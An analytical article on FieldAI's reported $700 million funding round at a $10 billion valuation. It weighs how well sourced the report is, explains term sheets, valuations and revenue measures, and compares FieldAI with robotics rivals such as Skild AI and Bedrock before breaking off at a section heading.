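# FieldAI's reported $700 million funding round at a $10 billion valuation

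## The reported round and the company behind it

FieldAI is a private company in Irvine, California, that writes software for robots but builds none itself. Customers run the software on other manufacturers' machines (robot dogs, humanoids, drones, wheeled vehicles), and it steers them through places such as construction sites and mines, where maps are often missing or out of date. On 2 October 2026, Business Insider reported that FieldAI was raising $700 million at a $10 billion valuation. Its reported valuation in August 2025 was $2 billion.

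A private company has no public share price. It negotiates its valuation with a few investors, and outsiders mostly learn the figure from unnamed sources, if at all. Whether $10 billion is sensible for FieldAI depends on what the company earns and how well its software works. The evidence on both is spread across press reports, engineering papers, field trials and accounts from building sites. This section starts with the deal, because parts of it are less settled than the headlines suggest.

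### What Business Insider reported

Stanciuc (2026), in *Robot software startup FieldAI is set to raise $700M*, retold the Business Insider story for the technology site The Next Web on the day it appeared. According to the story, FieldAI had signed a term sheet, and a person familiar with the deal gave Business Insider the $10 billion figure. The company did not respond to a request for comment. The story also put FieldAI's combined revenue and customer contracts at more than $135 million, which is not the same as annual revenue.

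A term sheet is a signed outline of an investment's main terms, including the amount, the price and the rights attached. After it is signed, the investors check the company's books and the lawyers write the full contracts. The money moves at the closing, when both sides sign those contracts. A term sheet usually doesn't oblige either side to complete the investment, but its clauses on secrecy and on not seeking other investors in the meantime are often binding.

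Nobody has named the investors, and the Chinese technology site IT之家 noted in *“机器人通用大脑”受追捧* (2026) that the lead investor was unknown. In a large round, one firm normally leads by negotiating the price, and it often invests the most. The lead is also the party most likely to have examined the company's accounts and contracts, so a $10 billion valuation would be more credible from a firm with a long record in robotics than from a newcomer.

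Several outlets carried the story over the next few days. *FieldAI Was Reported to Be Raising $700 Million* (2026), an item on the hedge-fund site HedgeCo.Net, lists SiliconANGLE and Benzinga among them. The HedgeCo.Net, IT之家 and Next Web accounts all rely on Business Insider and its one source, so they don't make the number more reliable, but they do add commentary. Stanciuc compared the deal with European robotics rounds, most of which went to companies that build machines. The HedgeCo.Net writer made the general observation, not specific to this deal, that rounds of this kind often draw on existing shareholders.

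IT之家's later report called the $10 billion a *post-money* valuation, meaning the value of the whole company just after the investment, including the new money. That affects the arithmetic, but Stanciuc and the HedgeCo.Net writer both wrote only of "a $10 billion valuation". IT之家 may have taken the term from the original story, or its writer may have assumed it, since many such figures are post-money. Post-money is the more likely reading, but a single retelling in translation is weak evidence for it.

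### Whether the round has closed

Stanciuc wrote that the round had not closed. IT之家 wrote that the signed term sheet meant the deal had perhaps not formally closed. That seems to be an inference from the term sheet, and Stanciuc may have made the same inference but left out the "perhaps".

*Field AI获7亿美元B轮融资* (2026), a short item published by the Chinese site DoNews on 8 October, reported that FieldAI had just announced the completion of a $700 million "Series B" (the second lettered round of venture funding). A disclaimer warns that an AI model generated the text automatically and that it is for reference only, so the item does not settle the matter. It names no investor, gives no valuation and quotes nobody. Its account of the company also looks old. It says that the technology has been tested and deployed at hundreds of complex industrial sites, and that the money will pay for product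 development, expansion abroad and more staff, all of which FieldAI had said in its August 2025 press release. Most likely, a program added the new sum to year-old text.

A listing on the jobs site Simplify is no better evidence that the round closed. Its *Field AI* page puts the company's total funding at $1.1 billion over three rounds. The $405 million that FieldAI announced in 2025 plus the reported $700 million comes to $1.105 billion, so the listing seems to count the new round as complete. But it cites no source, and the total could have come from the October headlines.

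FieldAI itself, however, has not announced the round. The press releases listed on its home page, *Field-Deployed General Robot Intelligence*, go from a 2 September 2026 item about the machinery maker Caterpillar to a 5 November item about the Japanese builder Kajima, with no funding news between them. No investor announcement had surfaced by early December either. The best sources for the claim that the deal has closed are DoNews and Simplify, and neither is good enough to rely on.

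As of early December 2026, the deal is most safely described as signed but unconfirmed. The silence does not mean it has failed. Two months from term sheet to closing is not alarming for a round of this size, and FieldAI has kept quiet about funding before. In August 2025 it announced two rounds at once, the first of which probably dated from 2024.

### FieldAI, its founders and its backers

The fullest independent account of the company is *FieldAI*, Cen's June 2026 profile for Contrary Research. Contrary is an investment firm and discloses that its clients may hold positions in the companies it describes. Much of the profile's technical description also follows FieldAI's own, but the profile is still a useful source for names and dates.

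Cen dates FieldAI's founding to January 2023. Ali Agha, the chief executive, had spent seven years at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the Californian centre that builds the agency's Mars rovers. One of his projects there, BRAILLE, sent robots without maps or GPS into lava-tube caves at Lava Beds National Monument to rehearse for Mars. David Fan, the chief technology officer, worked under Agha in JPL's aerial mobility group. The two built NeBula, navigation software designed to cope with uncertain sensor readings, and used it in robot competitions run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Cen calls NeBula the intellectual foundation of what FieldAI now sells. Industrial firms that had seen the robots at work, in one case 900 feet down a coal mine, began asking for the technology, and Agha and Fan left NASA to sell it.

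Two more people count as co-founders. Shayegan Omidshafiei, president and chief scientist, met Agha when both were doctoral students at MIT. He worked on reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) at Google and DeepMind, and joined FieldAI about a year after it started. Justin Saeheng was chief operating officer until he left in 2024. The common description of FieldAI as a company of ex-NASA people fits its two technical originators but leaves out much of the rest.

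FieldAI had about 30 employees at the end of 2024, according to Krystal Hu's August 2025 report for Reuters. Cen counted more than 180 in May 2026.

According to Cen, FieldAI attaches a box of sensors and computing hardware to a customer's existing robot. FieldAI's programs run on that box and replace the manufacturer's navigation software. Because everything runs on board, the robot can keep working underground or wherever the connection fails. Customers pay by subscription. Cen also cites a report, which she marks as unverified, that they pay an installation fee and then a recurring licence fee. The box makes each new site somewhat more expensive to serve than a software download would.

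FieldAI's home page lists eight industries, including construction, energy, mining, manufacturing, agriculture and "Federal", its term for US government work. Stanciuc named construction firms, data-centre operators and defence companies as buyers. The robots' work for these customers is more modest than the phrase "general-purpose brain" suggests. In 2025 Hu said the company was focused on monitoring and surveying in dirty, dull or dangerous places, with more complex physical work as a long-term goal. Cen's 2026 list still starts with tracking progress on a site and reading equipment, though it also includes moving objects around. A robot that photographs a building site every night is useful, but it is far from being able to do a labourer's job, and investors at a $10 billion valuation are presumably paying for at least some chance that FieldAI's robots will get there.

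FieldAI (2025) named its backers in a release of 20 August 2025. They include venture firms (Khosla Ventures, Canaan Partners and Prysm), the investment offices of Jeff Bezos (Bezos Expeditions) and Laurene Powell Jobs (Emerson Collective), the Singaporean state investor Temasek, and the venture arms of Nvidia, Intel and the mining group BHP. Samsung and Bill Gates's investment office, Gates Frontier, had invested earlier. Cen reports that Hyundai Motor Group invested an undisclosed sum in February 2026.

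The corporate investors on that list have their own reasons to invest. Nvidia sells chips and simulation software that robot developers use, BHP operates the kind of mine where such robots might work, and Hyundai has an interest in robots as a manufacturer. Such companies may invest to build a relationship with a supplier or customer, and may care less about the exact price than a fund that makes money only by reselling its shares.

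### What a robot foundation model is

FieldAI calls its technology Field Foundation Models. A foundation model is a large AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, that developers train once on a large amount of varied data and then use for many different jobs. Developers train a robot foundation model on data from many robots, places or tasks, hoping that it will also work on a robot, in a place or at a task that the training did not cover.

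SiliconANGLE's *Robotics software startup FieldAI raises $405M in funding* (2025) explained that a company automating a site used to need separate navigation software for each type of robot. It also had to give the robot a map of the site in advance, which could take weeks to make. On a construction site, the map would soon be wrong because the walls keep changing. If one model can handle any robot in any building without a map, most of that cost disappears, and the developer can sell the same product repeatedly.

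A model that controls many kinds of robot has to account for what each one can do, because the right action depends on the body. A robot dog can climb a kerb that would stop a small wheeled rover, and a passenger-sized vehicle may crush a board that the dog could walk along. Two robots can therefore receive identical camera images and need opposite commands. In Cen's description, FieldAI handles this with a component called the Dynamics Foundation Model, which combines physical principles, such as the resistance of the ground, with the robot's mechanical specifications to work out which movements are feasible. Another component divides tasks among several robots, and a safety layer filters commands before the robot acts on them. The system is thus made of several parts, although FieldAI speaks of "a single software brain". The term "foundation model" alone does not show how much of the work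 is done by a large trained network and how much by conventional engineering.

Cen sharply distinguishes robot foundation models from vision-language-action models. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, and developers usually build it from a model already trained on internet images and text. Cen objects that this training relies mainly on flat pictures, so a robot might recognise a ditch but misjudge whether it can step across. Robot foundation models, she says, learn physics directly from sensor readings, contact forces and the results of past movements. Agha makes the same pitch more bluntly, dismissing rivals' attempts to "shoehorn" language and vision models into robots.

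Vision-language-action models and robot foundation models overlap. Cen's own profile discusses π0, a model from the rival company Physical Intelligence. Its developers started with a Google model for images and language, then trained it further on data from seven kinds of robot carrying out 68 tasks. π0 therefore fits the ordinary meaning of both terms. Models are better distinguished by how much of their knowledge comes from robots and how much comes from the internet.

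The robot data is much of FieldAI's attraction for investors. SiliconANGLE reported that the company trains its models on data from the customer sites where its software runs, along with synthetic data from thousands of simulated robots. Kanu Gulati, a partner at Khosla Ventures, told Hu that a shortage of real-world data was one of the main constraints on robotics, and that a company with more robots at work would collect more of it. On this argument, better software wins more customers, and their robots send back more data, which improves the software further. Cen estimates that as of May 2026 the world had about 300,000 hours of data on robot *manipulation* (grasping and handling things), compared with roughly a billion hours of internet video. But she also describes FieldAI as a specialist in navigation and mapping, so most of what its fleet gathers today may do little to ease the shortage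 of manipulation data, the scarcest kind.

Her larger concern is that FieldAI's site data could lose much of its value if general models trained on internet images learn to reason well enough about physical space. In AI, general methods with a lot of computing power have repeatedly beaten systems that specialists built for one domain.

### How a start-up gets a price

When a start-up raises money, it creates and sells new shares. The start-up and its investors agree on a value for the company before the investment, called the pre-money valuation, and divide it by the number of existing shares to get the share price. The post-money valuation is that price multiplied by the total number of shares after the sale, so it equals the pre-money valuation plus the new money.

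Careful reporters specify whether a valuation includes the new money. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia-Backed Robotics Firm Generalist AI Valued at $2 Billion* (2026) described a $400 million round that valued Generalist at $2 billion "including the money raised". That is a post-money figure, so the company was valued at $1.6 billion beforehand and the new investors got 20%. Clark's *Anduril Seeks to Raise at Least $500 Million as Defense Stocks Rally* reported a "pre-investment valuation" of more than $7 billion for the weapons maker Anduril, which excludes the new money.

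The table below shows the two readings for FieldAI. The last row assumes, for illustration, that the company had 93 million shares before the deal.

| | If $10 billion is post-money | If $10 billion is pre-money |
|---|---|---|
| Value before the new money | $9.3 billion | $10 billion |
| Value after the new money | $10 billion | $10.7 billion |
| New investors' stake | 7% | about 6.5% |
| Price of one share | $100 | about $107.50 |

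Whether the $10 billion valuation is pre-money or post-money makes little difference to the new investors' stake, but it matters more to the claim that FieldAI's value has multiplied by five. A post-money valuation includes the cash raised in the round, so the gain for existing shareholders should be measured from the value after the last round to the value before this one. If the $2 billion of 2025 and the $10 billion of 2026 are both post-money, the existing shares went from $2 billion to $9.3 billion, a factor of 4.65. If the 2025 figure was pre-money and the 2026 figure is post-money, the factor falls to about four. Any shares issued between the rounds, to Hyundai or to employees, would slightly lower the gain per share. The rise is very large on any of these readings, but a factor of five is the top of the range.

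The $10 billion valuation is weak evidence of what FieldAI is worth. If it is a post-money figure, investors are buying 7% of the company, and the valuation applies the price they pay to the other 93%. That price reflects the views of the investors who like the company best. People who think FieldAI is worth $3 billion have no practical way to bet against a private company's shares, so their opinion doesn't affect the price. The price is even weaker evidence if existing shareholders supply much of the money, as the HedgeCo.Net writer thought possible, because a high valuation also raises the value of the shares they already hold.

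The new shares are also usually better than the old ones. Venture investors in the United States normally buy preferred shares, whose most common privilege is a *liquidation preference*. This lets the investors take back their original money before the founders and employees receive anything if someone buys the company. Suppose FieldAI's new investors held 7% with the simplest form of this right, and a buyer later paid $3 billion for the company. They would take back their $700 million, rather than the $210 million that an ordinary 7% would bring, and the holders of the other 93% would share the remaining $2.3 billion. Each percentage point would be worth $100 million to the new investors and about $25 million to everyone else, ignoring the similar rights that earlier investors probably have. The new investors would do better by giving up the preference and taking their 7% only if the company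 sold for more than $10 billion.

An investor with that protection can agree to a $10 billion valuation without believing that FieldAI would sell for that much. The price of the new shares includes the protection's value, but the headline valuation also applies that price to ordinary shares without the protection. No one has reported what rights the FieldAI term sheet contains. The HedgeCo.Net writer sensibly advised investors not to rely on the valuation until they know who led the round and what protections the new shares carry.

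Error in the other direction is possible too. A robot manufacturer or a large technology firm might pay extra to control the whole company, or to keep its software away from a competitor. Venture investors also consider unlikely but very large successes when they price a company. A one-in-ten chance of a business worth $100 billion, and otherwise nothing, is worth $10 billion on average, before discounting for the years of waiting. An investor could therefore think that FieldAI will probably disappoint and still find the price fair.

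### The earlier rounds, and how far the leaks proved right

FieldAI's first publicly reported valuation was $500 million. Investors including Nvidia valued the company at that amount in the summer of 2024, according to The Information, a technology news site. Hu later gave the same figure from her own sources.

In 2025 The Information cited one person with direct knowledge of new talks as saying that FieldAI was trying to raise several hundred million dollars at a $2 billion valuation. On 20 August the company announced that it had raised $405 million in "two consecutive rounds", listed investors and said the fundraising was oversubscribed. Hu's sources put the latest round at $314 million. SiliconANGLE reported $315 million and named Bezos Expeditions, Prysm and Temasek as the leads. GeekWire labelled the two rounds Series A and A1, which is presumably why a program writing about the next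 round would call it a Series B.

Subtracting $314 million from $405 million leaves $91 million for the earlier round. That would fit the 2024 investment at a $500 million valuation, but FieldAI's release did not date the two rounds. If the match is right and the valuations were post-money, each valuation was based on the sale of a smaller share of the company than the last: about 18% in 2024, about 16% in 2025 and 7% in 2026.

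The 2025 round is also the only available test of a leak about FieldAI's fundraising. The leak was right that the company was raising "several hundred million", and the round closed. The valuation can't be checked the same way, because FieldAI's announcement didn't give one. Hu attributed the $2 billion figure to people with knowledge of the matter. GeekWire took it from Axios and CNBC, and the CNBC text reproduced by OODA Loop cited someone who asked not to be identified when discussing financial information. It is reassuring that several newsrooms reported the same number, unless they all spoke to the same person or to people with the same interest in a high figure, which a reader cannot rule out. By June 2026, Cen was giving a valuation of over $2 billion without attributing it to unnamed sources.

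Based on that precedent, the $700 million deserves more trust than the $10 billion. Business Insider reported a signed term sheet, which is further along than the talks The Information reported in 2025. But no second newsroom has reported the new valuation from its own source. The fivefold rise in the headlines compares two figures that both came from anonymous sources.

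## Revenue figures and the prices of similar companies

FieldAI does not publish accounts. The only figure available for comparing its valuation with its sales is a reported total of more than $135 million in revenue and customer contracts. Its annual revenue is smaller than that total, and whether a $10 billion valuation looks ambitious or extreme depends largely on how much smaller.

### Where the $135 million comes from

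In June 2026, Business Insider reported that FieldAI had more than $100 million in revenue and contracts, and more than 30 customers. HedgeCo.Net attributes the $100 million figure to the company itself. The October update is less well sourced. In IT之家's retelling, a person familiar with the matter said that FieldAI had added at least $35 million since June. The same unnamed person apparently supplied both the $10 billion valuation and this newest evidence for it.

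Stanciuc cited $135 million across more than 30 customers, though the customer count appears to be carried over from June. That averages about $4.5 million per customer, but nobody has reported how the total is divided. If two national builders supplied half of it, the average would be the same, and losing one of them would hurt FieldAI badly.

There is little else to check it against. Cen found that as of May 2026 FieldAI had disclosed neither its full-year revenue nor its number of customers. In March Agha, the chief executive, mentioned several hundred "mission deployments", which outsiders cannot convert into revenue. In June he said the business had grown very fast over the previous few months.

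### One contract, three totals

Audited accounts report *recognised revenue*, which a company records when it delivers what the customer is paying for, regardless of when the cash arrives. *Run-rate revenue* is revenue from a recent month or quarter scaled up to a year, so it is higher than recognised revenue when a company is growing. The value of *signed contracts* is the total customers have agreed to pay over the full length of their agreements, including for years of service the company has yet to provide.

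The gap between these measures is wide because of how FieldAI charges. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, describes the same installation fee and recurring licence that Cen had marked as unverified. Neither gives a price, so the numbers below are invented.

Suppose a builder signs a three-year contract that starts on 1 July 2026. It pays $300,000 for installation and then $100,000 a month. At the end of December the supplier could describe this one customer in any of these ways:

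| Measure | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue recognised in 2026 | $300,000 + 6 × $100,000 | $0.9 million |
| Run-rate revenue in December | 12 × $100,000 | $1.2 million |
| Signed contract value | $300,000 + 36 × $100,000 | $3.9 million |

None of the three figures is misleading if the supplier labels it. Accounting rules might require the supplier to spread the installation fee over the contract, which would lower the top row. An investor who paid ten times "revenue" would pay $9 million or $39 million for the same customer, depending on which row the presentation used.

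FieldAI's reported measure adds revenue and contracts together. For the invented customer, the correct sum is $0.9 million already earned plus $3 million still to come, which is $3.9 million again. If the supplier added the year's revenue to the whole value of the contract, it would count $0.9 million twice and report $4.8 million. FieldAI has not explained its method. It also hasn't said whether the revenue part covers the past year or everything since 2023, or whether the contract part includes agreements that customers can cancel and options they haven't yet taken up. A pilot on one building site with an option to expand to fifty could add far more to the total if the option is counted.

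The method also affects what the rise since June means. If a supplier counts correctly, providing a month of service moves money from "still to come" to "earned" without changing the total, so only new business raises it. In that case, FieldAI signed at least $35 million of new business in about four months, or roughly $105 million a year. That would be an impressive rate for a company that had about 30 employees at the end of 2024. But if the contracts run for three years on average, $105 million of signings adds only $35 million to annual revenue. And if the company counts some money twice, part of the rise since June is old business counted again.

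### What FieldAI would have to earn

Dividing $10 billion by $135 million gives about 74. Investors call this ratio a *multiple* and normally calculate it from one year's revenue. FieldAI's figure includes future years, so 74 understates the multiple. If the whole $135 million came from three-year contracts that had just begun, a year's revenue would be $45 million and the multiple about 222. The multiple would be close to 74 only if customers had paid nearly all of the $135 million within the past twelve months, which is hard to believe of a company that sells subscriptions to builders and mines.

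The HedgeCo.Net writer asked how much of the price reflects contracted revenue and how much reflects "option value", meaning the chance that FieldAI's software becomes useful for far more than it is today. Ten times annual revenue is a good price for an established software company, and buyers who pay twenty times usually expect several more years of fast growth. At 20 times revenue, $45 million a year supports a value of $0.9 billion, and $135 million a year supports $2.7 billion. By this rough estimate, 73% to 91% of the $10 billion pays for business that FieldAI hasn't won yet.

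A $10 billion valuation would require annual revenue of $1 billion at a multiple of 10, or $500 million at a multiple of 20. The growth needed to reach either figure in five years depends on FieldAI's current revenue, which is unknown, so the table uses the two assumptions already made.

| Assumed annual revenue now | Yearly growth to reach $500 million | Yearly growth to reach $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
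| $45 million | 62% | 86% |
| $135 million | 30% | 49% |

At these growth rates, the new investors would only get their money back. An investor who wants to triple the money in five years, a return of about 25% a year, needs FieldAI to be worth $30 billion, which would take annual revenue of $1.5 billion or $3 billion. To reach that, revenue would have to grow from $45 million by 102% or 132% a year. The company would probably issue more shares along the way, which would raise the requirement further.

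Shield AI, which makes military drones and the software that flies them, is a useful comparison for growth of this kind. Fortune (2025) put its 2025 revenue at about $300 million and reported that its new chief executive, Gary Steele, planned to grow revenue by 70% to 100% a year until it reached $1 billion in 2028. Growth of 49% a year would be enough to reach that target. Shield AI already sells aircraft to several governments. FieldAI would have to grow at a similar pace for longer, although high percentage growth is easier from a small base.

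According to The Information's *Defense Startup Shield AI in Talks*, Shield AI was discussing a new round at a valuation of at least $20 billion, or about 67 times its 2025 revenue of $300 million. That multiple is close to FieldAI's 74, but Shield AI's is based on a year's revenue.

The multiple should also depend on the kind of revenue. Software companies get high multiples because another copy costs them almost nothing. FieldAI must also install and support its hardware box, which Sacra lists among the company's main risks. A dollar of installation fees is worth less to a shareholder than a dollar of recurring annual licence fees, and the $135 million contains an unknown mix of the two.

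### Rivals that sell a general robot brain

Start-up investors usually begin with what others have recently paid for similar companies, rather than with a table like the one above. For FieldAI, the obvious comparisons are Skild AI and Physical Intelligence, American start-ups that also write software for many kinds of robots. IT之家 remarked that the new round brought FieldAI close to both.

Skild AI raised $1.4 billion in January 2026 at a $14 billion valuation. Popa (2026) reported in *Skild AI hit $100M in run-rate revenue selling robots a brain* that by September the company had reached $100 million in recurring run-rate revenue, with hundreds of robots working at more than 60 companies, up from eight companies earlier in the year. Stanciuc rightly called this a stricter measure than FieldAI's, because it leaves out future years. Skild's valuation is 140 times its run-rate revenue. FieldAI's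 $10 billion valuation would be the same multiple if its run-rate were about $71 million, just over half of its $135 million total. A lower run-rate seems more likely, and would make FieldAI more expensive than Skild relative to revenue.

But the multiple of 140 compares a January price with September revenue. When Skild's investors agreed the price, the company's revenue for the latest full year was around $30 million, according to its president and co-founder, Abhinav Gupta, in an August interview with The Next Web, *The "GPT moment" for robots is already here* (Tutova, 2026). On that basis, they paid more than 460 times revenue. They were betting on growth, which came over the next eight months. FieldAI's backers can fairly cite this as a case where an outlandish multiple shrank quickly.

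Skild's revenue figures are also puzzling. The company says its first commercial deployment was ten months before the September announcement, or about November 2025, yet it had $30 million of revenue in 2025. Either nearly all of that arrived within a few weeks or much of it came from something else, such as paid development work. The September figure also works out at more than $100,000 a year for each robot, if "hundreds" means fewer than a thousand, which is a lot to charge for software. One possible explanation is that in April, as Cen reports, Skild bought a business from Zebra Technologies that makes software for coordinating warehouse robots. That business's existing customers could account for part of the jump from eight companies to 60, and growth from an acquisition is weaker evidence of demand for Skild's robot brain. None of the reports separates the acquired growth from the rest.

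Skild makes similar promises to FieldAI, but it is an imperfect guide to FieldAI's price because the two companies work in less similar settings. Cen says Skild works mainly in warehouses and other orderly indoor settings. Skild also charges robot makers a fee for each use, whereas FieldAI sells directly to the companies that own the sites. The Next Web last repeated the same valuation and run-rate on 28 October.

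Physical Intelligence's valuation has moved from the roughly $11 billion given in most reports of the FieldAI deal. *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) gives $11.5 billion for the round earlier in 2026 and cites a Bloomberg report that the company was in talks to raise at least $1 billion at about $20 billion. Two existing backers, Avenir and Lux Capital, were in talks to lead the new round. Bloomberg's sources said the company had no revenue, so its valuation can't be expressed as a multiple of revenue. Part of the new interest came from a test service, opened on 13 October, that lets outside developers adapt the company's models to their own robots.

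Physical Intelligence works mainly on handling objects, and Cen describes it as a research effort with no date for becoming a business. An investor in FieldAI can use Physical Intelligence's valuation to estimate what the market will pay for a strong team and the chance of a general robot brain, but not to judge what $135 million of revenue and contracts is worth. Investors willing to pay $20 billion for a company without revenue may find $10 billion cheap for one with some, but the comparison would reassure only someone who already trusted the $20 billion valuation.

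Stanciuc named Genesis AI, which has about 60 staff in Paris, London and the San Francisco Bay Area, as the nearest equivalent in Europe. Dina's *Genesis AI is in talks to raise about $500m* (2026) reported in July that the company was seeking that sum at a $3 billion valuation, a year after a first round of $105 million. This is the weakest of the comparisons, because no closing had been reported by early December and Genesis AI has also developed its own robot. It shows only that in mid-2026 investors were discussing a valuation in the billions for a very young company in this field.

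### Companies closer to FieldAI's present work

FieldAI's robots today mostly inspect, photograph and map difficult places. Other companies that earn money on the same sites are valued lower than FieldAI, in one case by a factor of more than 200.

Bedrock Robotics fits self-driving equipment to construction machines that its customers already own, starting with excavators. Dina (2026), in *Bedrock Robotics raises $600M at a $4.1bn valuation for robot diggers*, reported on 26 October that Bedrock had closed a $600 million round at a valuation of $4.1 billion including the new money, up from $1.75 billion in February. This is the best-documented price in the group, because the company announced it and the round has closed. The date is also within a month of the FieldAI report. Bedrock's business model is close to FieldAI's, because both companies retrofit other manufacturers' machines for builders.

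The two companies' machines do different work. Bedrock's excavators have done paid digging without an operator since mid-August, and a contractor can estimate what an hour of digging is worth from an operator's wages. An hour of site photography is harder to price. But Bedrock has started with only one kind of machine, while FieldAI says its software already runs on many. At $10 billion, investors would be valuing FieldAI, with its wider range of machines, at well over twice as much as Bedrock. Without a revenue figure for Bedrock, we can't tell which company is selling more.

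Of FieldAI's competitors, Exyn Technologies works in the conditions most like FieldAI's, according to Cen. It makes mapping equipment for mines, construction sites and hazardous industrial buildings where GPS fails, and people can carry it or mount it on a drone or robot dog. Exyn listed on the stock market in May 2026, raising $19.4 million at a market value of $44.3 million. Its 2025 revenue was $5.8 million, up 4.4% on the year before, and it lost $12.2 million. Its market value at listing was about 7.6 times its 2025 revenue. At that multiple, FieldAI would be worth about $1 billion even if it took in the full $135 million every year.

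Exyn is the only company here whose revenue figure comes from a listed company's accounts and whose shares the general public can buy and sell. But its market value is a poor guide to what a fast-growing rival should be worth. Exyn's revenue is barely growing and its losses are twice its revenue, so buyers should pay a low multiple for it. The listing was also tiny, and the price is from May. Exyn's revenue is more informative. The company was founded in 2014, and after more than a decade of selling robotic mapping to mines and building sites, it takes in less than $6 million a year. If FieldAI's total is correct, either it has found buyers that Exyn couldn't reach, or it sells them something much more valuable than maps.

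A third company, Gecko Robotics, builds robots that climb boilers and tanks to check them for damage. Cen says Gecko competes for the same inspection budgets. It reached a valuation of nearly $1.3 billion in June 2025, twelve years after its founding. Robotics valuations have risen since then, so Gecko's would probably be higher today.

| Company | Latest valuation | Revenue figure | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
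| FieldAI | $10 billion (October 2026, unconfirmed) | $135 million of revenue and contracts | 74, but not on annual revenue |
| Skild AI | $14 billion (January 2026) | $100 million run-rate (September 2026) | 140 |
| Physical Intelligence | $11.5 billion (2026); in talks at about $20 billion | None yet | None |
| Genesis AI | $3 billion (in talks, July 2026) | No figure | None |
| Bedrock Robotics | $4.1 billion (October 2026) | No figure | None |
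| Gecko Robotics | $1.3 billion (June 2025) | No figure | None |
| Exyn Technologies | $44.3 million (May 2026) | $5.8 million (2025) | 7.6 |
| Shield AI | At least $20 billion (in talks, 2026) | About $300 million (2025) | 67 |

The multiples range from 7.6 to 140, and half of the companies have none. FieldAI's price is easier to defend in a comparison with Skild than with Exyn. Which comparison is more appropriate depends on whether FieldAI is a general robot brain or an inspection business, and that has to be judged from its technology, not from prices.

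### Why investors might pay it

FieldAI's backers first point to demand. In its August 2025 announcement, the company attributed strong interest in its shares to "rapid customer adoption and multiple expansion contracts", in which existing customers buy more. Expansion contracts are better evidence of demand than first sales, because a large builder may try a robot dog out of curiosity but is less likely to pay for a second batch if the first wasn't worth the money. Cen thinks FieldAI probably sells this way on purpose, starting with a small deployment and expanding it. If so, the same 30 customers might eventually spend more than they have committed to in today's contracts. The HedgeCo.Net writer also thought that the $135 million would, "if sustained", give this round more support from revenue than many recent deals in the field. That is plainly true in comparison with Physical Intelligence.

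SiliconANGLE described FieldAI as selling one product for many machines. By the time of the 2025 funding, the company said its robots worked daily in construction, energy, manufacturing, urban delivery and inspection, according to PYMNTS's *FieldAI Raises $405 Million for Robotic AI and General-Purpose Robots*. A company that writes its software once and sells it to five industries can increase its revenue much faster than its costs.

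Physical Intelligence, by contrast, wrote in the post launching its developer service that construction, surgery and warehouse automation "each requires an entire company". It plans to supply the model and let others build those companies. If that is right, FieldAI, which had about 180 employees for its eight industries in May, will need either far more people or fewer industries, and either would justify a lower multiple of its revenue. Sacra lists a related risk, that general-purpose control across many robots and places remains unproven at scale.

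Each site also sends back data that can improve robots elsewhere. Cen quotes a 2026 talk in which Agha said that when a robot in Japan steps on wet concrete and learns from it, a robot in San Diego will have the same skill the next day. This method is called *federated learning*. Each robot's software learns from its own experience and passes on what it has learned without sending the raw recordings. The attraction for shareholders is that the leader's advantage should grow with time, which could justify an extreme price for whichever company is ahead. It is much less clear that FieldAI is ahead. Skild has hundreds of robots at twice as many companies as FieldAI, which has not published the size of its fleet.

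The necessary revenue looks modest compared with estimates of the market. Cen cites a forecast that spending on AI for robots and other physical machines will grow from $4.4 billion in 2025 to $23.1 billion in 2030. FieldAI could reach $1 billion with about 4% of the 2030 figure. But such forecasts are easy to make, and some of the numbers that accompany them don't fit the product. Cen counts more than 4.3 million industrial robots already in factories as possible customers for FieldAI's software, while conceding that this is a theoretical ceiling. Most of those robots are arms bolted to a floor, so they don't need navigation software. Sacra gives a narrower and more relevant estimate of $3 billion to $4 billion a year by 2030 for mining machines that navigate without GPS. FieldAI would need about a quarter to a third of that market to earn $1 billion from mines alone.

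### How independent the prices are

Sceptics object that the comparisons prove little because the same few investors back all the companies. Bezos Expeditions has invested in FieldAI, Skild and Physical Intelligence, and Bloomberg Government also lists it as a backer of the robotics start-up Generalist AI. Nvidia has invested in FieldAI, Skild, Bedrock and Generalist, and Temasek holds shares in FieldAI and Bedrock. A firm that owns part of several rivals gains on paper whenever one of them raises money at a higher price, because the new price makes the others look cheap.

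The investors who negotiated the prices, however, overlap less. SoftBank led Skild's January round, and Radical Ventures led Generalist's. CapitalG, a fund belonging to Google's parent company, led Physical Intelligence's round in November 2025 and co-led both of Bedrock's in 2026. Bezos Expeditions, Prysm and Temasek led FieldAI's in 2025. Only CapitalG led rounds at more than one of these companies. The claim that a small club sets all the prices therefore goes too far, although these firms certainly watch one another's deals, and an error in one valuation can spread to the next even without a common owner. FieldAI's new lead investor is unknown. If it already holds shares in Skild or Physical Intelligence, the objection will be stronger.

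The lack of published revenue is a more serious complaint. Of the five rivals that sell robot software or fit it to other people's machines (Skild, Physical Intelligence, Genesis, Bedrock and Exyn), only Exyn has to publish accounts, and its price is by far the lowest. Skild chose which figure to release and when. Investors in FieldAI's round will presumably have seen its contracts before they pay, so they know much more than outsiders do. Their price therefore deserves some weight, but outsiders know too little to treat the $135 million as an audited figure.

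### More money for every robotics company

Valuations also rise when investors have more money to put into the same companies. According to Cen's profile, PitchBook, which tracks private investment, counted $27.7 billion invested in robotics and physical AI start-ups in 2025, up from $13.7 billion in 2024. So far in 2026, large rounds at Skild ($1.4 billion), Bedrock (two rounds), Generalist ($400 million) and the European robot makers NEURA (up to $1.4 billion) and Humanoid ($152 million) add up to about $4.2 billion.

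Cen thinks the boom will help FieldAI, because investment in robots for hazardous places such as mines and energy plants grew by 128% in a year, and more robots would mean more machines that could run its software. This may be partly right. But investment in a start-up doesn't necessarily lead to robots working on customers' sites, and much of the money has gone to FieldAI's competitors.

The valuations of similar companies have also risen sharply. Skild's more than tripled in the seven months to January 2026. Physical Intelligence's doubled from $5.6 billion in November 2025 to $11.5 billion, and may now reach $20 billion. Bedrock's rose 2.3 times between February and October. A company that only kept pace with these companies since August 2025 might have expected its valuation to double or triple. FieldAI's rose fivefold, and its new contracts may well account for the extra increase, but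 not for the whole rise. Outsiders can't calculate the contracts' exact share because FieldAI gave no revenue figure in 2025.

### How far headline valuations overstate value

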